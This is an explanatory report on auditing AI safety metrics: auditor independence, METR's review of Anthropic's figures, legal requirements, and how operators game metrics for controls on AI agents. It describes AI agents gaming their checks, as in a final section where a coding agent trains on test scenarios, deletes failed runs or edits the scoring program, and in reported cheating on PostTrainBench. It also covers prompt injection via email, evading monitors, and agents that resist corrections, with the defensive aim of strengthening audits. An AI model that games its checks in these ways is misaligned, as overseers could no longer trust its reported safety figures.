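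Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the reform didn't succeed merely by attracting more honest people. The experiment can't show which change had the largest effect, because random assignment, central payment and repeated readings were introduced together.

The effect on false reports probably carries over to AI better than the effect on pollution does. An AI auditor who depends on the developer for work has much the same incentive to misreport as the auditors in Gujarat had. But the plants cut their emissions because a regulator received the reports and could punish them, and a developer that reports a false refusal rate may face no penalty.

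### AI Assurance Levels

"Independently audited" can mean anything from a recount of one file to months of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Recommended starting point for frontier AI generally |
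| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In the invented audit of the assistant with a 0.5% failure rate, an auditor at the lowest level might have recounted the results file and accepted the company's word that it had done only one run. An auditor who also obtained the usage log would come closer to meeting AAL-2. Even then, the company could have run other tests on an account it never mentioned. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule that out, and nobody yet knows how to do so at a large AI developer.

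A level describes how strong the evidence is, but a biased auditor could still misreport it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit and to observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and jobs at those companies. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies, and the Gujarat results suggest that this should be a high priority.

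### Grading independence

AI systems increasingly help with audits, which creates a problem that the factories didn't have. If a company's AI grader overlooks a certain kind of harmful answer, an auditor who re-scores the answers with the same model will probably overlook it too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol that grades an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. The second, "substrate", covers the technical components that the auditor's AI shares with the audited agent.

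| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two AI systems share | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | Signed records with outside witnesses, so later changes are detectable |
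| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No learned component | Records from secured computing environments, so that fabrication is detectable too |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because a company that wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. For example, a regulator's auditor gets a 0 if they run the company's model on the agent's own account of its actions.

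Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate how much a shared model can matter with an agent that checks invoices and misses 10% of faults. Internal auditors then run a second agent from the same model family. If nine-tenths of the first agent's misses come from blind spots that both agents have, the second agent catches about 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. If the internal team reports 60% of those, only 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9% of the missed faults are disclosed. Faults that leave no trace in the logs, such as an operator rewriting the logs afterwards, are not disclosed at all.

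Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to. If any two reviewers' mistakes have a correlation of ρ, then n reviewers are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about two independent votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 independent ones. An auditor who re-scores harmful conversations would do better to use people for at least part of the sample.

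Their calculations also suggest that an outside auditor isn't always better than an internal one. An external firm that uses the audited agent's own model family reveals 8.9% of missed faults in the worst case, while an internal team with different technology and secure records reveals 51.6%. An external firm with those same advantages reveals 77.3%, and the figure rises only to 85.9% if a regulator appoints the firm.

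Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs to these calculations without measuring any of them, and one looks far too high compared with the evidence from Gujarat. They assume that a firm paid by the company reports 90% of the faults it catches. In Gujarat, hired auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit when the true share was 59%, so they reported about 12% of the violations. If 12% replaces 90% in the model, the external firm's 77.3% falls to about 10%, and having a regulator appoint the auditor could add about 76 percentage points instead of 8.6. Who appoints and pays the auditor may therefore matter much more than the model implies, although the 12% and 90% aren't strictly comparable because some of the Gujarat auditors may never have taken proper readings.

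Using the lowest grade as the overall grade also misorders some audits. The internal team that reveals 51.6% of faults gets an overall grade of 1, but an audit with a 2 on every scale reveals only 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and want auditors to publish all three grades along with the overall one.

Evidence can earn a high grade and still be incomplete, so the protocol also requires every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. In the invented audit, that rule would have required the company to declare the 600 conversations its software had dropped as timeouts.

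### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's 2026 work on Anthropic shows what a company gives up by admitting an outside evaluator and what it can still withhold. The dispute was over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where its AI fits two years of research progress into one. The company plans to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor its AI development closely by then, so a figure below the threshold gives it more time to do both.

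In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and that its models had not reached the threshold. It invited METR to examine the claim. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks going through internal data, and Anthropic's private numbers gave a factor of 1.97. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

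METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's phrase "less than a factor of 2" was literally true of the 1.97 estimate, but readers might imagine 1.3 or 1.5 and wouldn't guess that the estimate was almost at the limit. The measurement is also too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's later estimate from Anthropic's benchmark scores as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic may well have believed its wording was fair, and a company intent on deception would have been unlikely to give METR the private figures. Still, the wording was more reassuring than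 the data, and outsiders learned this only because METR had seen the data. Anthropic later said in a stock-market filing that it had crossed the threshold, given its current pace and what it expected from future models.

The same investigation produced a longer assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators write that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

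In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR had agreed to the terms in exchange for unusual access, including scores for unreleased models and about 15 staff interviews. It kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

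McCandlish's argument is serious, but the redactions soon hampered public debate. In an exchange that Rodriguez reports, the philosopher Toby Ord objected that one of Anthropic's models came from a much larger training run, and that after allowing for this, the benchmark scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were the only part of the analysis Anthropic hadn't redacted, and weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. Shlegeris may be right, but Ord can't test the redacted evidence, so the public debate is about the weaker part of METR's case.

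Broader access also gives a company more to redact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. The reviewers had little formal protection because Anthropic could veto the entire review. However, Anthropic removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions, so the public could read everything the reviewers wrote.

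The deeper investigation would probably still score only 1 for evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, because Anthropic controlled most of the records. METR could question the material it received, but would have had trouble discovering anything Anthropic had not provided. The score reflects that real limit, though it seems harsh for one of the most thorough outside checks of an AI developer so far.

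Anthropic has since offered better terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that a METR team now has access much like an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six members, and that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted content. Newer evaluators get less favourable terms, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

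These terms came out of a dispute. According to the Reuters story in The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October 2026, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Both companies still choose their evaluators, and either could offer worse terms next year.

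### What the law requires

Two sets of rules apply specifically to developers of the most capable models. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

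| | EU Code of Practice and AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of evaluations | Signatories must test rigorously, with attention to validity and reproducibility | No standard for tests, but large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside assessment | Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but needn't use any |
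| False statements | The Commission can fine developers that answer its requests with incorrect or misleading information | Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Audit of reported numbers | Not required | Not required |

The Code comes closer to requiring an audit. A signatory must have an independent evaluator test its model for the most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. But an evaluator who runs new tests may not check the developer's own figures. The evaluator might find a failure rate of 2% with different prompts and never learn that the developer's published 0.5% left out an abandoned run.

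The Code also asks signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risk adequately. Gomez and colleagues see this as a natural job for internal audit. But this assurance concerns the company's processes and doesn't require anyone to recalculate a published metric. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It could use these powers to check a suspicious number, but it has no duty to do so.

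SB 53 relies more on the threat of punishment. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but a developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban on false statements also covers only catastrophic risk, roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A falsely reported refusal rate for questions about self-harm would usually fall outside it, although general laws against deceptive advertising might apply. The attorney general may also never learn of a false number unless somebody can examine the records. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

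New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the city's definition of an independent auditor covers only who controls the auditor, not shared technology or alterable records.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

Some audits are expensive, as companies can object, but checking one number costs far less than examining models and safeguards across a whole company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for independent evaluation of that broader kind. The reviewers in the invented audit needed about 330 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, their reading would cost $33,000, and even several times that amount would be small next to the cost of training a leading model. A regulator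 could limit the burden further by auditing a random sample of published metrics, since a company that doesn't know which metric will be chosen has to keep good records for all of them.

Audit costs would be harder for small companies to bear, so it makes sense for them to audit only the numbers that affect an important decision, such as a release or a large sale, and to accept a lower assurance level for the rest.

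Secrecy is a better objection, but it applies mainly to what the public sees. An auditor can examine sensitive files on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board, and in some cases a regulator, should receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one. SB 53 already lets developers similarly redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

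Most safety metrics also reveal less than the evidence that METR handled. A competitor learns nothing about how to train a model from reading "We estimate a failure rate of 1.2%, not 0.5%". Some test prompts about biological weapons are too dangerous to publish, but the auditor can still report how many the model refused. A company that wants to redact the corrected rate should have to give a much better reason than commercial sensitivity.

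The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem, and some measures that protect secrets would make it worse. According to the Reuters story, one proposal would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Random assignment, which was part of the reform in Gujarat, also needs several auditors to choose from. If only three organisations can do the job and two already work for competitors, only one is available to assign.

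Only some steps of an audit need a rare expert. Someone who understands how models work has to confirm which version the company tested and judge whether the prompts make sense, but ordinary auditors can trace a total to its records, compare it with a computing bill and look for missing cases. The police inspectorate in England and Wales prepared its auditors for similar work with a three-day course. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting AI auditors, with different certificates for different specialities, and forming consortia in which several organisations combine their skills. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

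Until there are enough auditors, regulators could start with the parts of the Gujarat reform that need the fewest people. Paying auditors from a common fund requires no extra auditors, and a small team could repeat a random tenth of the auditors' measurements.

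## Metrics for controls on AI agents and how operators can game them

The organisation that deploys an AI agent often has no part in building the model. A hospital or an online shop can buy access to a model and decide what the agent may do, who checks its work and how to count its mistakes. As the agent's operator, it usually also compiles the figures on how well its controls work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that finance has no shared way to describe or check an agent's reliability, so customers, boards and regulators depend on what the deploying institution says about itself. The guidance on model risk management that US federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 does not cover AI agents.

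### The controls

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. It would probably rely on five controls.

- Permissions limit what the agent can see and do. The refund agent can read orders and pay back money, but it can't change a customer's bank details.
- Human approval stops the agent at important steps. Any refund above £100 waits for an employee.
- Logging records what the agent did and which rule allowed it.
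- Shutdown lets someone stop the agent and cancel its credentials, the passwords and keys that let it into the shop's systems.
- Incident response covers what staff do after a mistake, such as recovering the money and finding the cause.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singaporean government agency, recommends building limits on riskier actions into the software instead of only instructing the agent. If someone tricks the agent, a payment tool that rejects refunds above £100 will still reject them, but the agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names ten principles for managing agents, including "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. It notes that some principles are easy to put into practice, while others, especially for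 groups of agents, are still research problems.

The right controls also depend on what an agent can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) ties controls to capabilities such as running code or making payments, and sorts the controls into three levels of importance. An operator could avoid an expensive control by leaving a capability off the agent's list, so an auditor should compare the list with the agent's actual permissions.

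### Five metrics and how to check them

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, survey attacks on AI agents and propose metrics for how well agents resist them. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, propose seven indicators for hospitals that run many agents, with thresholds for four levels of "maturity". The first metric in the table comes from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the third from IMDA, and the other three from Prakash and colleagues. The table names the framework when an indicator or check comes from one. Indicators and checks marked "adapted" apply general methods for checking safety metrics to the specific metric.

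| Metric | Formula | Indicator to read beside it | Audit check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action rate | Test scenarios with a violation ÷ all test scenarios | Rate for each kind of attack (Dehghantanha and Homayoun); share of ordinary tasks completed (adapted) | People re-score 10–20% of the results (Dehghantanha and Homayoun) |
| Recorded policy decisions | Tool calls with a recorded decision to allow or deny ÷ all tool calls | Share of calls denied (adapted) | Compare with the logs of the systems the agent used; send calls that the rules forbid (adapted) |
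| Override rate | Requests that people reject or change ÷ requests they review | Response times and unusual reviewers (IMDA) | Slip in requests that reviewers should reject (adapted) |
| Revocation time | Median time from an agent's retirement or change of role to cancellation of its credentials | Number and age of credentials that should no longer work (adapted) | Try the old credentials (adapted) |
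| Incident rate | Incidents ÷ (agents × months) | Incidents per completed task (adapted) | Rebuild both counts from business records (adapted) |

### Unsafe action rate

Suppose a tester puts the refund agent through 200 scenarios, 100 ordinary and 100 containing an attack, such as a customer's email with hidden instructions. The agent breaks one rule in each of 20 attack scenarios, so its unsafe action rate is 10%. If the operator adds 200 more ordinary scenarios, the rate falls to 5%.

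The operator could also switch to the policy adherence rate, Dehghantanha and Homayoun's term for the share of individual actions that comply with the rules. If each of the original scenarios takes 25 actions, 20 of the 5,000 actions broke the rules and the agent scores 99.6%. All these figures are correct, but a customer who wants to know how the agent copes with attacks needs the share of attacks that succeeded, which is 20% and doesn't change when the operator adds ordinary scenarios.

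An operator can also lower the rate by making the agent timid, so readers need to see how many ordinary requests it completed too.

Operators can also lower a reported failure rate by running each scenario fewer times. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend running each scenario several times and suggest counting it as a failure if any run fails, since an attacker can keep trying. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of runs and the runs are independent, it will fail about 41% of scenarios when each is run five times. An operator that switches back to single runs without disclosing it can report that the failure rate dropped from 41% to 10%.

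Strict rules can push honest operators towards gaming, too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest, as examples, 100 trials for each kind of attack and a rule that an update must not raise the agent's unsafe action rate by more than two percentage points for any of them. Suppose the true rate is 10% for each of four kinds of attack and an update changes nothing. Chance alone will push at least one of the four measured rates up by more than two points about 73% of the time. Operators would soon learn to rerun the test until the agent passed. With about 2,200 trials for each kind of attack, the false alarm rate would be closer to 5%.

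### Recorded policy decisions

The easiest way for an operator to record a policy decision for every tool call is to write one rule that allows everything. The operator can then report that 100% of calls had a policy decision, without restricting the agent at all. The share of denied calls would be zero, which is a reason to look further, but a well-behaved agent may also have almost none. An auditor can distinguish the two cases by sending a few calls that the written policy forbids and checking whether they are denied.

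Calls can also bypass the software that records decisions. Suppose the software lists 9,500 calls, each with a decision, while the shop's own order, payment and email systems show 12,000 calls from the agent's credentials. The true share of calls with a recorded decision is 79%. On the healthcare scale, the operator drops from the top level, which requires 95%, to the second of four levels, which requires 60%.

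Prakash and colleagues also weaken their definition in that paper, first asking for a recorded decision and the version of the policy behind it, then asking only for the percentage of "tool calls logged" in their table of thresholds. A log entry can show that the agent paid a refund without showing that any rule was applied. An agent that can run code can also put 500 refunds into one script, which may count as a single call with a single decision.

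Even complete records don't prove that permissions work. IMDA describes a more direct test at City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company whose agent answers employees' questions about the business. Testers from the consultancy Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights to try to get information from four areas of the business. For example, a user cleared only for property data might ask indirectly about a hotel's revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those given to authorised users to see whether anything had leaked.

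### Approval without real review

A low override rate can mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that the reviewers miss most of them. If reviewers never reject a good request,

override rate = share of requests that are bad × share of bad requests that reviewers catch.

An override rate of 1% fits an agent that makes a bad request 1% of the time and reviewers who catch every one. It fits equally well an agent that makes a bad request 10% of the time and reviewers who catch a tenth of them. To find out which is true, someone can run a seeded test. Suppose an auditor slips 50 bad refund requests into the queue and the reviewers reject five. Their catch rate is about 10%, so about 10% of the agent's real requests are probably bad, and most of those get through. (With only 50 seeded requests, anything from about 5% to 30% is plausible.)

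IMDA advises operators to track the override rate and how long reviewers take. It warns that a low rate may signal rubber-stamping, and quick responses may signal fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These metrics are useful to an operator that wants to know how well its reviewers are working, but an operator that only wants good figures could game them. It could raise the override rate by telling staff to reject a harmless request now and then, or lengthen review times by disabling the "approve" button for the first 20 seconds.

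Variation in review times is harder to fake. A reviewer who reads the requests will usually spend longer on a £5,000 refund with a long correspondence than on a £101 refund for a broken kettle. If the reviewer reads nothing and only waits out a forced delay, the two take about the same time. Workload also shows how much time reviewers have to read. An employee who handles 400 requests in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, even without breaks.

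IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from the norm. This could identify a careless reviewer on a careful team, but on a team where nearly everyone approves everything, it would flag the only reviewer who reads the requests.

A single approval can also cover many actions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent and one of IMDA's case studies, can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. If a programmer approves a command once and the agent runs it 500 times, an operator could report 500 "human-approved" actions after one click. Operators should report approvals and actions separately.

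Tencent sensibly chose this design because people who face constant requests stop reading them. CodeBuddy asks again when a command that resembles an approved one looks suspicious. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, also lets its coding agents run some commands in an isolated environment without asking each time. A fall in the number of approvals is therefore poor evidence of gaming, since it may give reviewers more time for the requests that matter.

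### Time to revoke credentials

A median does not show how long the slowest cases take. Suppose a hospital retires 21 agents, cancels the credentials of 11 within a day and never cancels those of the other ten. Its median cancellation time is no more than a day, well within the 48 hours that Prakash and colleagues require for their top level. If the hospital's software calculates times only for cancelled credentials, it will leave out the ten that were never cancelled.

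Operators can also make the time taken to cancel an agent's access look shorter by choosing a later start date. If a hospital retires an agent on 1 March, requests cancellation of its access on 20 March and cancels it on 21 March, it can report 20 days by counting from the retirement or one day by counting from the request. An auditor should take the start date from the record of the decision to retire the agent.

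Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask for the slowest cases as well as the median for a related metric, the time it takes to contain an incident. Operators should report both for credentials too, and publish how many credentials belonging to retired agents still work. The healthcare framework's count of "orphan" agents, which run without an active owner or approval, is already a partial check. But an operator that has lost track of an agent may not know to count it.

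Cancelling an agent's own credentials may not stop all the work it started. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* points out that an agent may already have given keys and tasks to other agents, which carry on after it stops. An auditor should therefore try every key the retired agent held or passed on, using a harmless request such as reading a test record.

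### Incident rate and the choice of denominator

Suppose the refund agent handles 2,500 refunds in a month. The shop logs each one as four actions: opening the order, checking the policy, paying the customer and sending an email. Staff find 12 incidents in these 10,000 actions, a rate of 1.2 per thousand. The next month the agent handles the same number of refunds, with 12 equally serious incidents, but new software breaks each action into four smaller ones. The log now has 40,000 entries, so the rate falls to 0.3 per thousand.

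| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds handled | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Logged actions | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Incidents | 12 | 12 |
| Incidents per 1,000 logged actions | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Incidents per 1,000 refunds | 4.8 | 4.8 |

A statistical test would make the improvement look more convincing, even though better control did not cause it. Comparing 12 in 10,000 with 12 in 40,000 gives a z-score of about 3.7, which rules out chance for practical purposes.

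The shop may not have meant to mislead anyone, since more detailed logs make it easier to find out what went wrong. There is also no agreed unit it should have used, so an operator can change the unit without breaking any standard. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) lists what to log, and at what level of abstraction, among the open research questions. An auditor could get the number of refunds from the shop's accounts and would notice that logged actions per refund had risen from four to 16.

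Counting incidents per agent, as Prakash and colleagues do, allows the same trick. An operator with 100 agents and 12 incidents in a month has a rate of 0.12, which exceeds the second level's limit of 0.10. If it replaces each agent with four specialists that share the work and still has 12 incidents, the rate falls to 0.03, within the third level's limit of 0.05. The operator may also have a good reason for this change, because IMDA notes that specialised agents can each have narrower permissions. Measuring incidents per completed task would show whether the change helped.

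The incident count also depends on how many incidents staff catch, which a seeded test can estimate. A simple count gives a wrong refund of £5 the same weight as one of £50,000, so an operator should also publish the losses.

### What the frameworks do about gaming

Several published frameworks contain provisions that would make some of this harder. Most of them have had little testing.

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), by three IBM employees, presents a general framework, and *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) presents one for military agents.

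| Framework | Provisions that limit gaming | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Override rates, response times, checks on reviewers, logs that nobody can delete | Company case studies of agents and their controls |
| AGENTSAFE | Signed logs, records of every human decision, independent monitoring agents | A plan for validation, without results |
| Healthcare indicators | Seven thresholds that an operator must meet at the same time | A simulation of three invented hospital organisations |
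| Military Control Quality Score | The lowest of six scores, disguised test commands, hidden thresholds | One invented drone mission |

Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues wrote the University of California, Berkeley's Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk* reports that the profile calls for continuous measurement instead of periodic audits, which would make it harder for an operator to make its controls look better just before an inspection.

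According to Stanford Law School, the Profile also recommends human checkpoints after an agent has worked unsupervised for a certain time or made a certain number of calls to other software. Stanford objects that the important decisions may come before the threshold. This is a fair objection for a refund agent that pays out wrongly on its tenth call and stops for review on its hundredth. The article also argues that agents don't work in separate steps where a checkpoint would fit, but CodeBuddy does stop before particular commands.

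An operator could also avoid these checkpoints by dividing the work among agents. If the limit is 100 calls per agent, four agents can complete a 300-call job at 75 calls each without triggering a review. Gaming the incident rate works in the opposite direction, because logging more actions lowers the rate. If the checkpoint limit and the incident rate both count the same kind of action across the whole job, an operator that splits actions to lower its incident rate will face more checkpoints.

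### What AGENTSAFE and the healthcare simulation can show

Under AGENTSAFE, software records and cryptographically signs each human decision to approve, change or refuse an agent's action, so operators can monitor how often people override the agent. But a signed approval doesn't show that anyone read the request, and a log that only the operator controls would still get a low grade for evidence under Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed protocol.

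The framework also asks operators to guarantee how quickly they can stop an agent. In one example, a hospital must halt any unauthorised attempt to read patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. AGENTSAFE's proposed test bank has only 50 to 100 scenarios. Even if the hospital stopped the agent in time in all 100 drills, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. Showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 drills without a failure. An operator that hasn't run a test on roughly that scale should report the 99.9% as a target rather than a result.

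The healthcare framework requires operators to meet all seven thresholds at once, so an operator can't make up for slow revocation with excellent logs. However, the operator still supplies all seven numbers, and the thresholds rest largely on expert judgement and assumptions.

Prakash and colleagues compared their full framework with three alternatives in 12,000 simulation runs, each covering six months. In the medium-sized organisation, the median revocation time was 3.1 days under the full framework, compared with 15.5 days under a lighter approach based on general US guidance for AI risk. Incidents per agent per month were 0.12, compared with 0.24 under the lighter approach. But the researchers had assumed that their framework would detect 78–92% of problems and the lighter approach 25–50%, and most of the advantage came from those assumptions. Adding more runs makes the averages more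 precise but doesn't make the assumptions more realistic.

In the simulated runs without governance, Prakash and colleagues checked whether a high share of orphan agents, or of agents that had drifted from their approved settings, came before a month with more incidents. In the medium-sized organisation it did, with correlations of about +0.6. In the large one the correlations were about −0.47, so more orphan agents went with fewer incidents the next month. The researchers suspect that incidents had levelled off while the other problems kept growing. Whatever the reason, a regulator couldn't use these metrics as warnings in the same way for every operator, even in a simulation.

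### Test commands that look routine

Sahoo's Control Quality Score measures how much control people have over military AI agents at a given moment. It is the lowest of six scores, each from 0 to 1. Three cover whether the agents interpret orders as intended, respond to corrections and share the operator's assessment of the situation. The other three cover how much of a budget for irreversible actions remains, how recently the agent and operator compared information, and what share of a group of agents still responds properly. When the Control Quality Score drops below 0.6, software restricts the agents to reversible actions, and it tightens the limits if the score falls further.

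To keep the score up to date, the system sends small, harmless corrections, such as an order to turn a minor sensor slightly. These probes must look exactly like routine commands, or an agent could obey them and resist the corrections that matter. Similarly, when an auditor tests human reviewers with seeded refund requests, the requests should arrive in the normal queue, in the normal format and at ordinary times, or the reviewers will read only the seeded ones.

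Sahoo has commanders schedule the probes, which is a weakness if anyone judges commanders by the results, because they could choose quiet moments and easy corrections. Sahoo also expects agents to start ignoring small corrections before large ones, but the invented mission doesn't test this.

The gaming that Sahoo considers comes from enemies, who might feed false data to the system to lower the score and force the agents into a restricted mode. The proposed defences are to vary the thresholds within approved ranges and keep some of them secret. An operator who wants to continue a mission has the opposite motive. The score for irreversible actions is

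1 − (irreversibility used / budget),

and the commander sets the budget. If the agents have used 4 units of a budget of 5, they score 0.2, which would restrict them severely. If the commander raises the budget to 10, they score 0.6, and nobody has undone a single action. An auditor should therefore ask when the commander set the budget and whether it changed during the mission.

Sahoo's example shows, apparently by accident, how much such settings matter. The score for corrections is the agent's measured response divided by a target, capped at 1. At the start of the mission, a response of 0.92 gives a score of 0.92, which implies a target of 1. When one drone later carries out only 40% of a correction, it scores 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With the original target, both this score and the overall score would have been 0.40, instead of 0.67 and 0.58. An overall score of 0.40 is right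 at the edge of the next level, where agents need explicit permission for each action.

### Frameworks that measure gaming directly

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) comes closest to explicitly naming an anti-gaming indicator. It concerns personal AI agents that work for someone over long periods, and its main metric is return on investment, not safety. It pairs this metric with a "gaming rate" and warns that when the gaming rate rises, the return is no longer valid because it counts false successes.

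The paper tells teams to read its metrics in a fixed order. They first look at the return and the cost of each verified success, then at the gaming rate. Next they check whether the agent responded to the changed incentive, how quickly the effect faded and whether it would carry over elsewhere. Finally, they look at how the system divides work between large and small models, since sending everything to one of them suggests that the system no longer weighs cost against ability.

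Anyone who reads a safety figure should check for gaming first, whether or not the figure has improved. An operator's incident rate can stay flat because its staff record a smaller share of incidents as the real number rises. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* advises looking at the return first and says that nothing else matters if it is flat, but this order would be wrong for a safety metric.

A gaming rate for the refund agent could be the share of its reported successes that prove false when somebody checks a random sample. If the shop reports that 99% of refunds were correct and an auditor finds mistakes in 12 of 300 refunds sampled from that 99%, the gaming rate is 4% and about 95% of all refunds were correct. The name would be unfair to an honest shop, because the 4% would also include ordinary errors.

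*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) comes close to proposing an audit of the metric itself. At least three AI evaluators of different designs score each agent, using test items from a large bank that changes regularly. Periodic "meta-audits" then check that the evaluators haven't become too similar, and replace any whose agreement with the rest exceeds 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is meant to stop agents from learning to pass the tests, but using several evaluators would also make it harder for an operator to pick one lenient grader. The 0.95 limit is questionable, though, because good evaluators should agree almost perfectly on clear cases, such as an agent that has sent money to the wrong person. A test full of such cases could lead to the replacement of a good panel. A meta-audit of the evaluators also wouldn't reveal that an operator had left incidents out of the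 log.

PostTrainBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can train other models, already makes its headline score depend on an integrity check. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test data. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, describes how a signal for cheating determines which performance results count. An operator's dashboard could similarly show the monthly incident rate only after the agent's log had matched the payment system's records. Until then, it would show the number of transactions that nobody could account for.

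## When the measured AI agent can change its own score

An operator can publish a gamed safety metric even if none of its staff gamed it, because an AI agent may have done so. Suppose the online shop tells a coding agent to improve its refund agent until the unsafe action rate falls below 2%. The coding agent works in a folder that holds the test scenarios, the log of results and the program that calculates the rate. It could make the refund agent safer, but it could also train the refund agent on the test scenarios, delete failed runs from the log, or edit the program so that some violations no longer count. In each case, the manager sees a rate of 1.5%, believes it and publishes it.

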